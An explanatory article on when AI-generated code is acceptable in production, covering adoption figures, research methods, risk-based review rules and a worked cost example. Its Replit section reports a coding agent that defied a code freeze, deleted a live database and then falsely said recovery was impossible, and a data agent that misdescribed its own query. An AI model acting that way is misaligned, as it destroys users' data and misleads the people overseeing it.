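# Whether AI-generated code is acceptable in production systems: defects, security, maintainability and how engineers decide

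## What AI-generated code is and what "acceptable" means

AI-generated code is source code written by a large language model, usually from an instruction in ordinary English. As of late 2026, it makes up most of the new code at several large technology companies. Much of it runs in production systems, meaning software that users or a business depend on, rather than trials, demonstrations or private tools. Engineers disagree about when generated code may go into such systems and how much of it a person has to read first.

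### From a prompt to a running system

Suppose an engineer needs to make a web shop show prices in euros. The engineer types this request, called a prompt, into a tool built around a language model. In a code completion tool, the model suggests the next few words or lines at the cursor, and the engineer accepts them or keeps typing. In a coding agent, the model reads files, edits code, and runs commands and tests in a loop until it marks the task as done. The program that gives the model tools, context and rules, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is called a harness.

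Either way, the result is a change to an existing code base, which most companies check before it reaches users. The engineer or the agent opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. Automated tests then run the program and compare its behaviour with what the team expects. Many teams add static analysis, which inspects code without running it and looks for patterns that signal bugs, weaknesses or poor structure. A reviewer, traditionally a colleague, reads the changed lines and approves them or asks for corrections. The team then merges the change and deploys it to the machines that serve users. Careful companies deploy in stages, using canary releases, which give the new version to a small share of users first, and feature flags, which let the team turn off new behaviour without another release.

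When Google said AI generated 25% of its code, The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter issue *The Pulse #113* reported that the company used heavy test automation, canarying and feature flags, and still required human review of generated code. Some companies have since added a model to the review step. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an automated reviewer built on Claude, the company's own model, checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge.

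Hardly any of this machinery is new, but the share of the code that someone has read before it reaches users varies a great deal.

People read nearly all the code that completion tools suggest, because each suggestion is short. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu et al., 2026) describes the completion tool that Google's engineers use. The model can return at most 128 tokens (word fragments), the average accepted suggestion adds 62 characters, and engineers reject more than half of the suggestions they see. With a companion feature for small edits, the engineer selects some code, types an instruction such as "add tests", and gets a proposed edit with the changed lines marked. Engineers accept 68% of these edits. The team regarded reading time as a main drawback of the feature, and cut it by 7% by displaying the changes more cleanly.

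An agent hands over a whole change at once, perhaps across many files. The supervising engineer decides how closely to read the finished change and the test results. Close reading gets harder as the amount of code grows. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) cite a C compiler that Anthropic published, where Claude was the top contributor with 3,957 commits (saved sets of changes) and nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks. They reasonably doubt that anyone thoroughly reviews all the code that arrives at such a pace.

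The third way of working is vibe coding, in which a person describes what they want, runs the result, and accepts it with little or no reading of the code. They learn whether the program seems to work, but nothing about what isn't visible on the screen. The same model can be used in all three ways, so you can't tell from the label "AI-generated" how much anyone checked the code.

### How much new code AI writes

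The most quoted figure comes from Google. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported in April 2026 that chief executive Sundar Pichai had put the share at 75%, up from 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025. The figure includes only code that engineers have approved, and Pichai did not say what it is a percentage of. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) was still citing it six months later.

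The measured share of AI-generated code depends heavily on whether pasted text is counted. Tabachnyk and colleagues measured this share at Google over four weeks in March 2025. They divided the characters that engineers accepted from AI suggestions by all the characters that engineers accepted, typed or pasted, leaving out very large pastes. The share was 28.7%, but it rose to 70.6% when they excluded all pasted text. These percentages imply that out of every 100 characters, about 29 came from AI suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. An earlier Google Research post, *AI in software engineering at Google*, had used the definition that excludes pastes. Under both definitions, code that an engineer copies from a chatbot window would count as a paste rather than as AI, while a suggestion that the engineer accepts and then rewrites still counts as AI.

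Anthropic counts lines merged to production, which is closer to what most people have in mind. In May 2026 it attributed more than 80% of those lines to Claude, up from a low single-digit percentage before it launched Claude Code in February 2025. Its leaders have also cited 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The gap between the two counts used to be much wider. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an outside estimate for 2025, put the share at about 50% of merged lines, and probably nearer 90% with single-use scripts included. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in a high number, but it explains what it counted. It also concedes that its attribution has gaps and that other automatic generators, not people, produced some of the lines not credited to Claude.

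Other companies' figures are harder to compare. Fortune (2026) reported in January that engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI put the share at 100%, but only for their own code. The same article gave about 30% for Microsoft as of April 2025. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports the Microsoft remark as 20% to 30% of the code in some projects, which is a weaker claim. Snap reports at least 65% of new code. Meta's figures, also in TechSpot, are targets. It wanted 55% of code changes in certain groups to be "agent-assisted" by the end of 2025, though such a change might contain one generated line or a thousand. For the first half of 2026, it wanted 65% of engineers on some teams to use AI for more than three quarters of the code they commit.

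Nobody has a good figure for the industry as a whole. According to EconoTimes, Sonar, which sells code-analysis software, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals, who guessed on average that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* cites a lower, second-hand figure of 26.9% of production code across 4.2 million developers between November 2025 and February 2026. Its accuracy depends on the method used to detect AI code. A quarter to two fifths is therefore a reasonable guess for the turn of the year, and given how fast Google's share rose, the share is probably higher now.

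### How researchers know that a model wrote the code

AI-generated code looks much like human-written code, so any study of it needs other evidence of where the code came from. The choice of evidence affects what researchers can find.

The cleanest way to study AI-generated code is to give a model a set of tasks in the laboratory and examine the output, because the code's origin is then certain. But no engineer has corrected this code, no reviewer has rejected any of it, and it never has to fit into a ten-year-old system. Failure rates from such experiments therefore measure a model's unedited output, while the code companies ship has gone through at least part of the process described above.

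Commit signatures give a closer view of AI use in real projects. Git, the standard system for recording code changes, stores an author with every commit, and many AI tools sign their work. Liu and colleagues searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to March 2026 for four kinds of signature: agents' account logins, author names such as "Cursor Agent", email addresses such as Anthropic's no-reply address, and "Co-authored-by" lines at the end of commit messages. They started with 587,118 candidate repositories, kept established ones with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), and found about 302,600 signed commits in more than 6,000 repositories.

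A signature is good evidence that an AI tool took part but poor evidence of how much it wrote, since a person may have edited the code before committing it. A missing signature doesn't show that a person wrote the code, because accepted completions and code copied from a chatbot leave no trace in Git. Any "human" control group drawn from unsigned commits will therefore contain an unknown amount of AI code, and that amount grows every year. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they study only visible AI work. Public repositories may also differ from the private code of a bank or a hospital.

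Configuration files are a less precise sign of AI use. Cursor and Claude Code read instructions from files with recognisable names, so a repository that contains one probably has developers who use the tool. Researchers can then compare the project before and after the file appeared, as He and colleagues did for 807 repositories that adopted Cursor. This comparison measures effects on the whole project, including those of AI-generated code not credited to the tool. However, it doesn't identify which lines the model wrote, and the result also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the project around that time.

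Companies with full logs of their engineers' editors, such as Google, can do better than any of these methods. Outsiders cannot check their figures.

### Defects, security and maintainability

Complaints about AI-generated code run together three concerns that need different checks.

Code has a defect when it does not do what somebody asked of it. Liu and colleagues give an example from librealsense, Intel's software for depth cameras. GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, so the script crashed when it reached that line. The fix came three weeks later. Tests are meant to catch such defects, and researchers call code that passes them functionally correct, at least for the behavior the tests check.

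A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. Code can pass every test of its expected behaviour and still have one, because attackers supply unexpected input. In another project, hysteria2, Copilot wrote a command that runs through the system's shell, which is a known risk because an attacker who controls part of such a command can append another. This command was fixed text, so an attacker couldn't alter it, but it would have become dangerous if a later change had let user input in. Security tools flag the pattern in either case, so a study's count of "security issues" may include code that attackers can't exploit. Such counts often use CWE numbers, which label classes of weakness, rather than CVE numbers, which label individual published vulnerabilities.

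Maintainability is how easily the next engineer can change the code. Code can work and be safe but still be so tangled or repetitive that later changes take much longer. Such patterns are called code smells, and the extra work of changing code that was written in a hurry is called technical debt.

Research has covered correctness more than security or maintainability. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviews 24 empirical studies (22 in some passages). Eighteen measured correctness, 13 security and 12 maintainability, and many measured more than one. Fourteen varied the prompt, 11 the task, 10 the model, 8 the programming language and 7 the way the person and the model worked together. One study reduced weaknesses in generated Python by adding security instructions to the prompt, and others changed the quality of the code by feeding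 error messages and static-analysis warnings back to the model. The studies report improvements as well as risks, and the review does not combine their results into a single rate.

These results are not a reliable guide to the tools of late 2026. Many of the studies tested Copilot, ChatGPT or Bard on short puzzles, including 2,033 problems from the interview-practice site LeetCode. An agent that runs its own tests inside a large code base does a rather different job.

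The maintainability results have a deeper problem, which Garousi and colleagues point out: researchers mostly inferred maintainability from static analysis and seldom tracked how much work the code took to maintain. A static analysis tool counts smells and broken style rules, or computes cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a piece of code. These scores are available as soon as the code is written, but they stand in for the time an engineer later spends working out what a function does and changing it without breaking anything else. To measure that time, researchers would have to give people the code and a change to make, or watch a project for months. One study in the review did look at how much developers modified ChatGPT's code before merging it, but maintenance begins after the merge. So when researchers report that generated code is more or less maintainable,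 it usually means that a tool issued fewer or more warnings. Those warnings are useful, but they won't reveal that a neat function duplicates one the team already had.

### Acceptable compared with what?

All code has faults, so one useful way to judge generated code is to compare it with what a human would have written for the same task under the same deadline. That standard is lower than engineers tend to think. When Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on past changes to its own code, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Engineers whom the company considers among the best in the world at this work had let those bugs reach production.

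Many people at Anthropic thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026, though some disagreed. Anthropic staff work for the vendor and are unusually experienced with its models, so the same may not be true at other companies. Sometimes the realistic alternative to AI-generated code is no code at all. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors at Anthropic. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

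Even if AI-generated code has no more defects per line than human-written code, a system can end up worse off because there is more code. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this figure overstates the productivity gain, but the extra code still makes more work for everyone who handles it later. If each line is as likely to be faulty as before, there are eight times as many faults, and the number of people available to find them has not grown to match.

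The other comparison is with what the system can tolerate. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much damage a piece of code can do if it is wrong, given the data, money and systems it can reach. A mistake in an internal chart wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while a mistake of the same size in a payment service can charge thousands of customers twice. The harm to those customers is the same even if a human engineer might have made that mistake, so code can be as good as a human's and still not be good enough. Code that is worse than a good engineer's may be acceptable where a failure does little harm and is easy to undo.

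## Deciding how much checking a piece of code needs

How much checking a change needs depends mostly on what happens if it is wrong, so engineers have to sort changes before deciding which ones to read. According to *The future of software engineering* (2026), a report on a February retreat of senior engineers, one participant wanted companies to stop asking whether someone had reviewed the code and instead ask how much a failure could affect and whether the checking is proportionate.

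Most teams have little choice but to check some changes more closely than others. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. Half already required an extra human review for high-risk changes, but a rule like that still requires deciding which changes are high-risk.

### Likelihood, impact and detectability

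Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, proposed three factors for deciding how much checking code needs in *I still care about the code* (2025): how likely something is to go wrong, how much damage it would do, and how likely she is to catch it.

The probability of a mistake depends on the task as much as on the model. Böckeler asks whether the problem is simple or complex and whether the model has the context it needs. In *When Should You Trust AI-Generated Code?*, Programmer DD summarises a fuller version of her scheme with two more questions: whether the model saw enough code of this kind in training, and whether the existing code base is well organised. For example, an agent might do well on a web form in a popular framework but badly on a twenty-year-old billing system.

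InfoQ's (2026) report on a talk Böckeler gave in March describes this as the only new factor of the three, since experienced developers should already know how to judge the others. In InfoQ's *From MCP and Vibe Coding to Harness Engineering*, she says engineers learn to judge it only by using the tools for a while. That makes it the least reliable of the three. An engineer's feel for one model may be wrong for the next, and a newcomer has no feel for any of them.

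Some companies estimate the probability that a code change will cause problems by analyzing the change itself. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, 2026) describes models that do this for Amazon's Prime Video, where the usual way to avoid outages during live events was to block all changes. The best model caught 83% of risky changes on average across Prime Video's own data and a public dataset. The structural complexity of the code was a much stronger predictor than the number of lines added or deleted, which was noisy. So twenty lines of nested conditions may deserve more attention than five hundred lines of page layout. The study covers code changes in general, not specifically AI-generated ones.

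Impact, or blast radius, is how much damage a failure would do. Böckeler judges it by imagining that she is on call. Her scale runs from a proof of concept to a business workflow that could get her out of bed at 2 a.m. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, lists what raises or lowers impact. More users make a small failure more harmful, tightly coupled components let it spread, and sandboxes and other barriers contain it.

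*AI code quality* (Hall, 2026) describes a small omission with far-reaching effects. An agent adds a retry around a payment call but leaves out the idempotency key, a label that lets the payment provider recognise a repeated request. The change looks reasonable and works whenever the first attempt succeeds. But if the provider charges the card and its reply gets lost, the retry charges the customer a second time.

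Detectability includes both whether tests or a reviewer may catch an error before release and whether monitoring or a customer complaint may reveal it afterward. A crash is obvious within minutes, but a tax calculation that rounds the wrong way can run for months, with each order adding to the cost.

Böckeler would accept working code without review if an error is unlikely, harmless and obvious, but she wants intensive review and a fallback if an error is likely, damaging and hard to spot. Most work is in between, including a project in which her team used AI to write specifications of an old system before replacing it. She rated the likelihood, impact and detectability of errors all medium, because the model often struggled with its instructions, thousands of outside partners relied on the system, and there were no existing tests to compare against. The team ran each prompt several times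 to deal with the unreliable output, and planned to bring in domain experts and build tests comparing the old and new systems to make errors easier to find. Rating the factors separately helped the team see which weakness each check had to address, which a single rating of "medium risk" would not have done.

### Undoing a mistake and building on one

Böckeler's scheme treats reversibility as part of "impact", but it deserves its own question because similar-looking changes can differ greatly in how easily they can be undone. Hall wants the team to explain, for every change, how they will know if it is wrong after deployment and how they will back it out. If a new page layout is wrong, the team can redeploy the previous version. If a change has deleted records or sent customer data to the wrong people, restoring the old code prevents further damage but doesn't repair what has already happened.

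In 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing it, deleted data from a user's application database. The user recovered the data, but the application could have been broken in the meantime. Replit responded by separating development data from production data by default and keeping the agent away from production data during development. The same error would then destroy only expendable test data, though the agent was no less likely to make it.

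The remaining factors are how long the code will live and who else will build on it. Erik Schluntz, a researcher at Anthropic, focused on these in a 2025 talk, transcribed in Sozai's *Vibe coding in prod*. He argued that agents would soon produce a day's or a week's work at a time, too much for anyone to read. Managers have always had this problem, and they solve it by checking results. For example, a chief executive who isn't an accountant can still spot-check figures in the accounts.

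Schluntz made one exception, for technical debt, because he knew of no good way to assess it without reading the code. His solution was to keep unread code in "leaf nodes", features at the edge of a system that nothing else depends on, so that any technical debt stays contained there. Engineers still have to understand the core, since later work will build on it.

Schluntz's main example was a 22,000-line change, written largely by Claude, to the code that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, a way of training models. People spent days on the requirements. They designed stress tests for stability and made the system's inputs and outputs easy for a person to check, so that they could verify it without reading every line. When an audience member asked about security, Schluntz said that the system ran fully offline.

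Being a leaf limits how far a piece of code's technical debt can spread, but not the damage it can do to users. A button that exports customer records to a spreadsheet is a leaf, since no other code depends on it, but it could still give one customer's records to another. Schluntz did say in his talk that whoever directs the model must know enough to recognise what is dangerous. His rule works as a test of maintainability, but a team needs a separate test of what the code can reach.

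In *Vibe Coding* (2026), the software engineer and writer Martin Fowler says he thinks code that nobody has read is best kept for disposable software used only by its author or a few collaborators who accept the risks.

### How companies sort their code

Company schemes from 2026 turn these judgements into rules, so that the outcome doesn't depend on who decides. The simplest schemes sort tools by who will use them. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), a report on a second retreat in June, describes green, amber and red tiers. Anyone may build a tool for personal use, a tool for the team requires training, and a tool for the whole company requires professional engineers. Staff can apply these tiers without reading any code, but the tiers don't take into account which data the tool can reach.

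Others sort each change by what it affects. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how Vercel, a web hosting company, uses a language model to label every pull request in its largest code base as high-risk or low-risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure are high-risk and always need a human reviewer. Changes to styling, documentation, tests or features that are switched off are low-risk and can merge without one. Regardless of the model's label, a change to 100 or more files is always high-risk, and changes to certain protected files always need human review.

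Vercel tuned the labels to err towards "high", because wasting a review is better than shipping risky code unread. Even so, the model labels only 92% of security changes as high-risk. It can also miss risks caused by omitted code, because it has to quote evidence of risk from the changed lines and defaults to "low" if it finds none. Hall's missing idempotency key would leave no line to quote, though the payments category ought to catch it in this case.

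Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, describes a stricter checklist at Ona, which sells the review tool. To count as low-risk, a change must have fewer than 1,000 lines and must not touch the database structure, the definitions of shared data formats, infrastructure settings, login and permission logic, or audit logging and monitoring. Excluding monitoring is sensible because a change that breaks it also hides later errors. Ona doesn't let engineers classify their own changes, because they would have a reason to call them low-risk. The list doesn't include payments, although the tool can still send anything doubtful to a person. Another company would need to write its own list.

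*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a machine learning model that scores how likely each change is to cause a production incident. At one possible setting, it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that go on to cause incidents. Each part of Meta can set its own threshold, depending on how much risk it will accept. By default, the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify for automated review, compared with the safest 20% from most AI tools and bots and the safest 50% from approved automated procedures. A plausible reason for the stricter limit on people is that an approved procedure makes the same narrow kind of change each time, whereas a person could be changing anything.

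### A worked example

Suppose an agent writes two pieces of code of about 150 lines each. One is a script that draws a weekly sales chart for an internal meeting. The other is a payment endpoint, the part of a web shop's server that receives an order and charges the customer's card. The expected loss from shipping either one unread is

chance of a harmful defect × chance that nobody notices it in time × cost if nobody does.

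A review is worth doing if it prevents more loss than it costs. The figures below are illustrative, including the assumption that a review catches half of the defects that would otherwise be missed.

| | Chart script | Payment endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful defect | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that nobody notices in time | 50% | 20% |
| Cost if nobody does | $200 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss without review | $20 | $2,000 |
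| Loss that a review prevents | $10 | $1,000 |
| Cost of the review | $50 | $400 |

The endpoint has better tests than the script, and it has a lower defect rate because the team gave the agent a careful specification. Even so, the endpoint needs the review and the script doesn't.

Swapping the script's and the endpoint's inputs one at a time shows that cost matters most, because it varies so much more than the other inputs. The script would be even less worth reviewing if it had the endpoint's defect rate or its better tests. With the endpoint's cost, however, the script's expected loss would jump from $20 to $20,000. An endpoint that could do only $200 of damage would have an expected loss of $2. The script's defect rate could rise fivefold at most, to 100%, while the endpoint's cost is a thousand times the script's.

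When a defect would be expensive, the defect rate and the chance of missing a defect also affect whether review is worthwhile. Reviewing the endpoint is no longer worth the $400 it costs if the defect rate falls below 2%, or if the chance of missing a defect falls below 8%. A staged release can also reduce the expected loss. If the team first releases the endpoint to 5% of customers and any defect shows up at that stage, the cost of a defect falls to about $10,000 and the expected loss to $100. The staged release then prevents more loss than the review does, and adding the review would not be worth $400. But a double charge that happens only when a bank is slow to reply might not show up among so few customers, and then the full cost applies.

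### Where the estimates go wrong

The calculation is only as accurate as the estimated defect rate. Suppose the team believes the endpoint has a 1% chance of a harmful defect, but the true figure is 5%. The review seems to save $200 and costs $400, so they skip it. At the true rate it would save $1,000, so each skipped review loses them $600 on average.

Some evidence suggests that people err in this direction, though none of it measures the error directly. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found that agent-generated code had more redundancy and technical debt per change than human-written code, yet reviewers felt better about the agents' code. GitHub sells a coding agent, so it has no interest in exaggerating this. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by the research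 group METR in which developers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had worked 19% slower. The experiment measured speed rather than defects, and the tools are long out of date, but it shows that experienced people can misjudge their own work with AI by a wide margin.

Ewerlöf suspects that people who don't read AI-generated code are the most confident in it. This is an opinion, but a plausible one, because someone who never reads the code rarely sees the errors that would lower their confidence. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), a plan for a study of developers' habits, notes that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is finishing the task.

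The best way to decide how much checking code needs is to count the errors that get through. Vercel merged 671 low-risk changes without review and reverted none of them, compared with 2 of 513 low-risk changes that were reviewed. Reverts undercount errors, though, because they include only those that someone noticed. Comparing revert rates can also mislead. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the customer-service software company reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. Intercom did not match the two groups for difficulty or risk, so the gap may only mean that people got the harder work.

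Engineers can count ordinary defects accurately and still know little about the worst ones, which may account for most of the expected loss. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed large technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. Many are routine, but a small fraction cause severe incidents through subtle interactions, incomplete validation or wrong settings.

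Vercel's clean record over 671 changes doesn't rule out rare, expensive failures. Suppose one low-risk change in a thousand causes an incident costing $500,000. The expected loss is then $500 per change, which is more than the endpoint's review cost, but a team with that incident rate would get through 671 changes without an incident about half the time. Vercel puts the upper limit of its own revert rate higher, at 0.6%, or about one in 170. The chance of such an expensive failure in a styling change is surely much lower than one in a thousand, but the reason to believe this is how little styling code can affect, not the 671 changes.

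The same problem limits Meta's score. At the setting that catches 60% of the changes that cause incidents, the other 40% pass as safer. An average is also the wrong guide when a loss would close the company, because a bankrupt start-up has no later savings to offset it. For payments, authentication and irreversible changes to data, a fixed rule that someone must check the code is therefore safer than a new calculation each time. The rule doesn't guarantee a good check. In Vercel's trial, the only rollback that involved an incident came from a change the model had labelled high-risk and a human had approved.

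Finally, code can become riskier after someone has classified it, often without being edited. The chart script is worth reviewing once a wrong chart would cost more than $1,000, which could happen the first time a manager uses it to decide how much stock to order. A familiar example is a prototype that becomes permanent. Another is a switched-off feature, which Vercel classes as low-risk. It can't hurt anyone until somebody switches it on, and the team then has to judge it again as live code.

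Participants at the June retreat heard about an accountant who built an app with Copilot and, on the AI's suggestion, used a tunnelling service that connected it to the open internet. The app exposed customer data. A personal tool belongs in the green tier, but connecting this one to the internet moved it out of that tier without anyone deciding that it should. Engineers should therefore reassess code when there is a change in who uses it or what it can reach, as well as when the code itself changes.

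Companies can't count on people to notice that moment. Participants at the retreat suggested continuously scanning the logs of conversations with agents for dangerous patterns, because training courses can't keep up with weekly model releases. Access controls are a more dependable safeguard. Without permission to read customer records, the accountant's app could not have exposed them, whatever tier anyone had assigned it.

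## One-off scripts, prototypes and other throwaway code

In February 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X. He described accepting every change without reading it, pasting error messages back into the tool without comment, and asking for random changes when the model couldn't fix a bug. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". A year later, in a post reprinted in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026), Karpathy explained that people had mostly used the method for fun projects and demos because models were still weak.

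In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) gave reasons for that limit that don't depend on the model, so they still apply now that models have improved. If a developer has reviewed the code, tested it and could explain it to someone else, Willison considers that ordinary software development rather than vibe coding, even if a model wrote every line. His own rule for production code is never to commit anything he couldn't explain. He recommends vibe coding for low-stakes projects, where a bug or a security hole wouldn't lose anyone money, damage their reputation or do worse harm. Even then he warns about passwords, private data and services that charge by usage, because some people have run up thousands of dollars in charges after forgetting to set a billing limit.

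Willison's own distinction has since become less clear. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, Willison (2026) admits that he no longer reads every line that agents write for him, even in production code. He compares this to using another team's image-resizing service, whose code he would read only if something went wrong. The comparison makes him uneasy because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose, and because each time unread code works, he becomes more likely to trust an agent when he shouldn't. He still calls it "grossly irresponsible" to vibe code software for other people.

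Ewerlöf lists four kinds of product whose code nobody strictly needs to read: personal software, proofs of concept, throwaway automation and "weaponized AI", which people use to harm a target. The first three can tolerate errors, while errors in weaponized AI affect someone other than the user. For throwaway automation, he adds the condition that somebody validates the results.

Throwaway code can do harm even if it runs only once. A thirty-second script can empty a database, and an analyst's one-off query can put a wrong number in front of a board. Leaving such code unread is reasonable when a person can check or undo the result with less effort than it would take to read the code, and that matters more than how long the code will be kept. How to check or undo the result depends on the kind of code.

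### Data analysis run once

An analysis only has to read data, so the engineer can give the agent a read-only database login. Code that nobody has reviewed then can't damage the data, but it can still leak whatever the login can access or give a wrong answer.

Wrong answers from AI agents usually look normal. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined the failures of an existing data-analysis agent on 1,054 benchmark tasks. The agent scored zero on 580 of them, and in 405 of those cases (70%) it delivered a normal-looking result. The tasks were hard, and the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is well short of the best available, so a stronger one should fail less often. But these errors got through even though the agent already checked its own work in a loop.

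The errors in two of the examples can be found without reading the code. In one task, the agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side, but it matched every row of one list with every row of the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. In another, it combined two tables with an inner join, which keeps only the rows that have a match in both, and lost a whole year of data. Counting the rows would reveal the first error, and checking that the results still covered all ten years would reveal the second.

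The analyst can next check the totals. If a script breaks down revenue by region, the regional figures should add up to the revenue in the company's accounts. This check catches missing and duplicated rows, but not every mistake. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of a query that runs cleanly but groups the data by the wrong key. If a script groups sales by delivery address when the question was about billing address, every regional figure may be wrong even though the total matches. The analyst can catch this by calculating one region's revenue separately, for instance from the invoices.

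The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for such checks. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* gives another example, in which the agent writes that its analysis left out trial accounts when its query had included them. Searching the result for a known trial account would show whether they were included.

Software can do some of this checking. Yan and colleagues built a system that, among other things, rejects suspicious operations such as a join with no matching condition. Errors in transforming data affected 3.7% of its delivered answers, compared with 12.4% for the existing agent, but errors in choosing which data to use fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Such a join is suspicious whatever the question, but only someone who knows what the question meant can tell whether "customers" should include people who cancelled last month. An analyst with ten minutes to check an unread analysis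 should spend most of that time on which rows and dates it used.

Errors in a throwaway script's output can do harm long after the script has finished running. In June 2025 the news organisation ProPublica described a script that Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, wrote to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. He used AI to help write the code and finished the first version on his second day. The script sent the opening pages of each contract to an older OpenAI model, which extracted the contract's value and then assessed whether the department could do without the contract. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

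The model made this error when it read the contracts, so the wrong values appeared in the output but not in the script. They were easy to find there, because a count of repeated values would have shown the same figure 1,100 times. ProPublica noted in a companion analysis that the correct values were also in USASpending, a public database. Lavingia said that staff later corrected the errors and that people made the final decisions. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on his list that the department had cancelled. The wrong values may not have affected those cancellations, because the script flagged contracts to cut in a separate step.

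### Scripts that change data

A migration script moves data into a new structure, and a clean-up script deletes data that nobody needs. Both usually run once, and both need permission to change or delete data, so neither can run with a read-only login.

The best-documented failure of this kind predates coding agents. In April 2022, a clean-up script at Atlassian, the company behind the project-tracking software Jira, deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes (Atlassian, 2022). The script was meant to remove one outdated app from those sites. The team that requested the deletion had supplied the sites' IDs instead of the app's, and the deletion interface accepted either without a warning.

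Atlassian had taken three precautions that many teams would consider thorough, but none could have caught the wrong identifiers given to the script. Colleagues reviewed which interface the script called and how, but not the list of identifiers. Engineers tried the script in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, but the wrong identifiers didn't exist there. They also ran it successfully on 30 real sites first, but those identifiers came from an earlier, correct list. Because the code worked as written, reading it more closely would not have protected any sites, whether a person or a model had written it, but looking up a few of the identifiers would have.

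Thanks to backups, no customer lost more than five minutes of data. But some had no access for up to 14 days, because Atlassian knew how to restore one site but had no process for restoring hundreds at once. Its monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions went through a standard procedure. Atlassian first learned of the problem from a customer's support ticket, eight minutes after the script started.

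Atlassian then committed to "soft deletes", in which a system first hides data and erases it later. By November 2022 it had also cut the number of its services that could delete sites. Both measures work whether a person or an AI writes the script.

### The Replit deletion

Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025, and its actions were at least as much the cause as any code it had written. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been building an app with the agent for nine days. According to SaaStr, he had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. After some queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that wiped the production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

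The agent then replied that recovery was impossible. It was wrong, and Lemkin restored the data himself. He told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's answer. Much of the press coverage, including SFist (2025), quoted messages in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked". A model can write this about any mistake it is asked to explain, so the messages are weak evidence of why it ran the commands.

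Reading every line of the app's code would not have let Lemkin prevent this, because the commands were not part of the app. The agent could delete the data because its login allowed it to. Lemkin's team hadn't realised that the preview and live versions of the app shared one database. The freeze was only an instruction in a prompt, which a model may not follow, whereas a database always rejects a command from an account that lacks the right permission.

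Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company now keeps development and production data separate, and according to its current documentation, the agent can read live data only through a read-only copy. The agent can still affect live data indirectly. When a user publishes the app, Replit applies the agent's structural changes from development to the live database, so a column the agent removed in development would disappear from the live data too. Replit flags risky changes, lets the user try them on a migrated copy of the live data, and waits for approval, but the user still has to understand what they are approving. If the agent has renamed a column and the user doesn't confirm that it was a rename, the data in that column is lost.

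### One clean-up script from request to run

Suppose a web shop with 50,000 customer accounts wants to delete those unused for three years. There are about 4,000 of them, according to a monthly report. The figures in this example are invented, but the mistakes it describes are common.

The engineer first writes down that about 46,000 accounts should remain afterwards and that the number of orders on record should not change. She then gives a coding agent a copy of the database with scrambled names and addresses, but no login for the real one. She asks for a script in two parts. The first part, a dry run, lists the accounts to delete without changing anything. The second deletes only the accounts on a list that someone has approved.

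The dry run lists 9,300 accounts, more than twice as many as expected. The extra accounts belong to people who order by phone. These accounts have no login date, and the script treats an empty date as "never logged in". The agent's reading of the request was defensible, so the engineer revises the request to define an unused account as one with neither a login nor an order in three years. The next dry run lists 4,012 accounts.

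That is close to the report's figure, but a list of about the right length can still contain the wrong accounts. The engineer searches it for accounts that obviously shouldn't be there, such as those with an active subscription, an unpaid invoice or money left on a gift card. She finds twelve with gift-card balances. A random sample of twenty accounts would have included at least one of these only about 6% of the time. With the twelve removed, the list has exactly 4,000 accounts.

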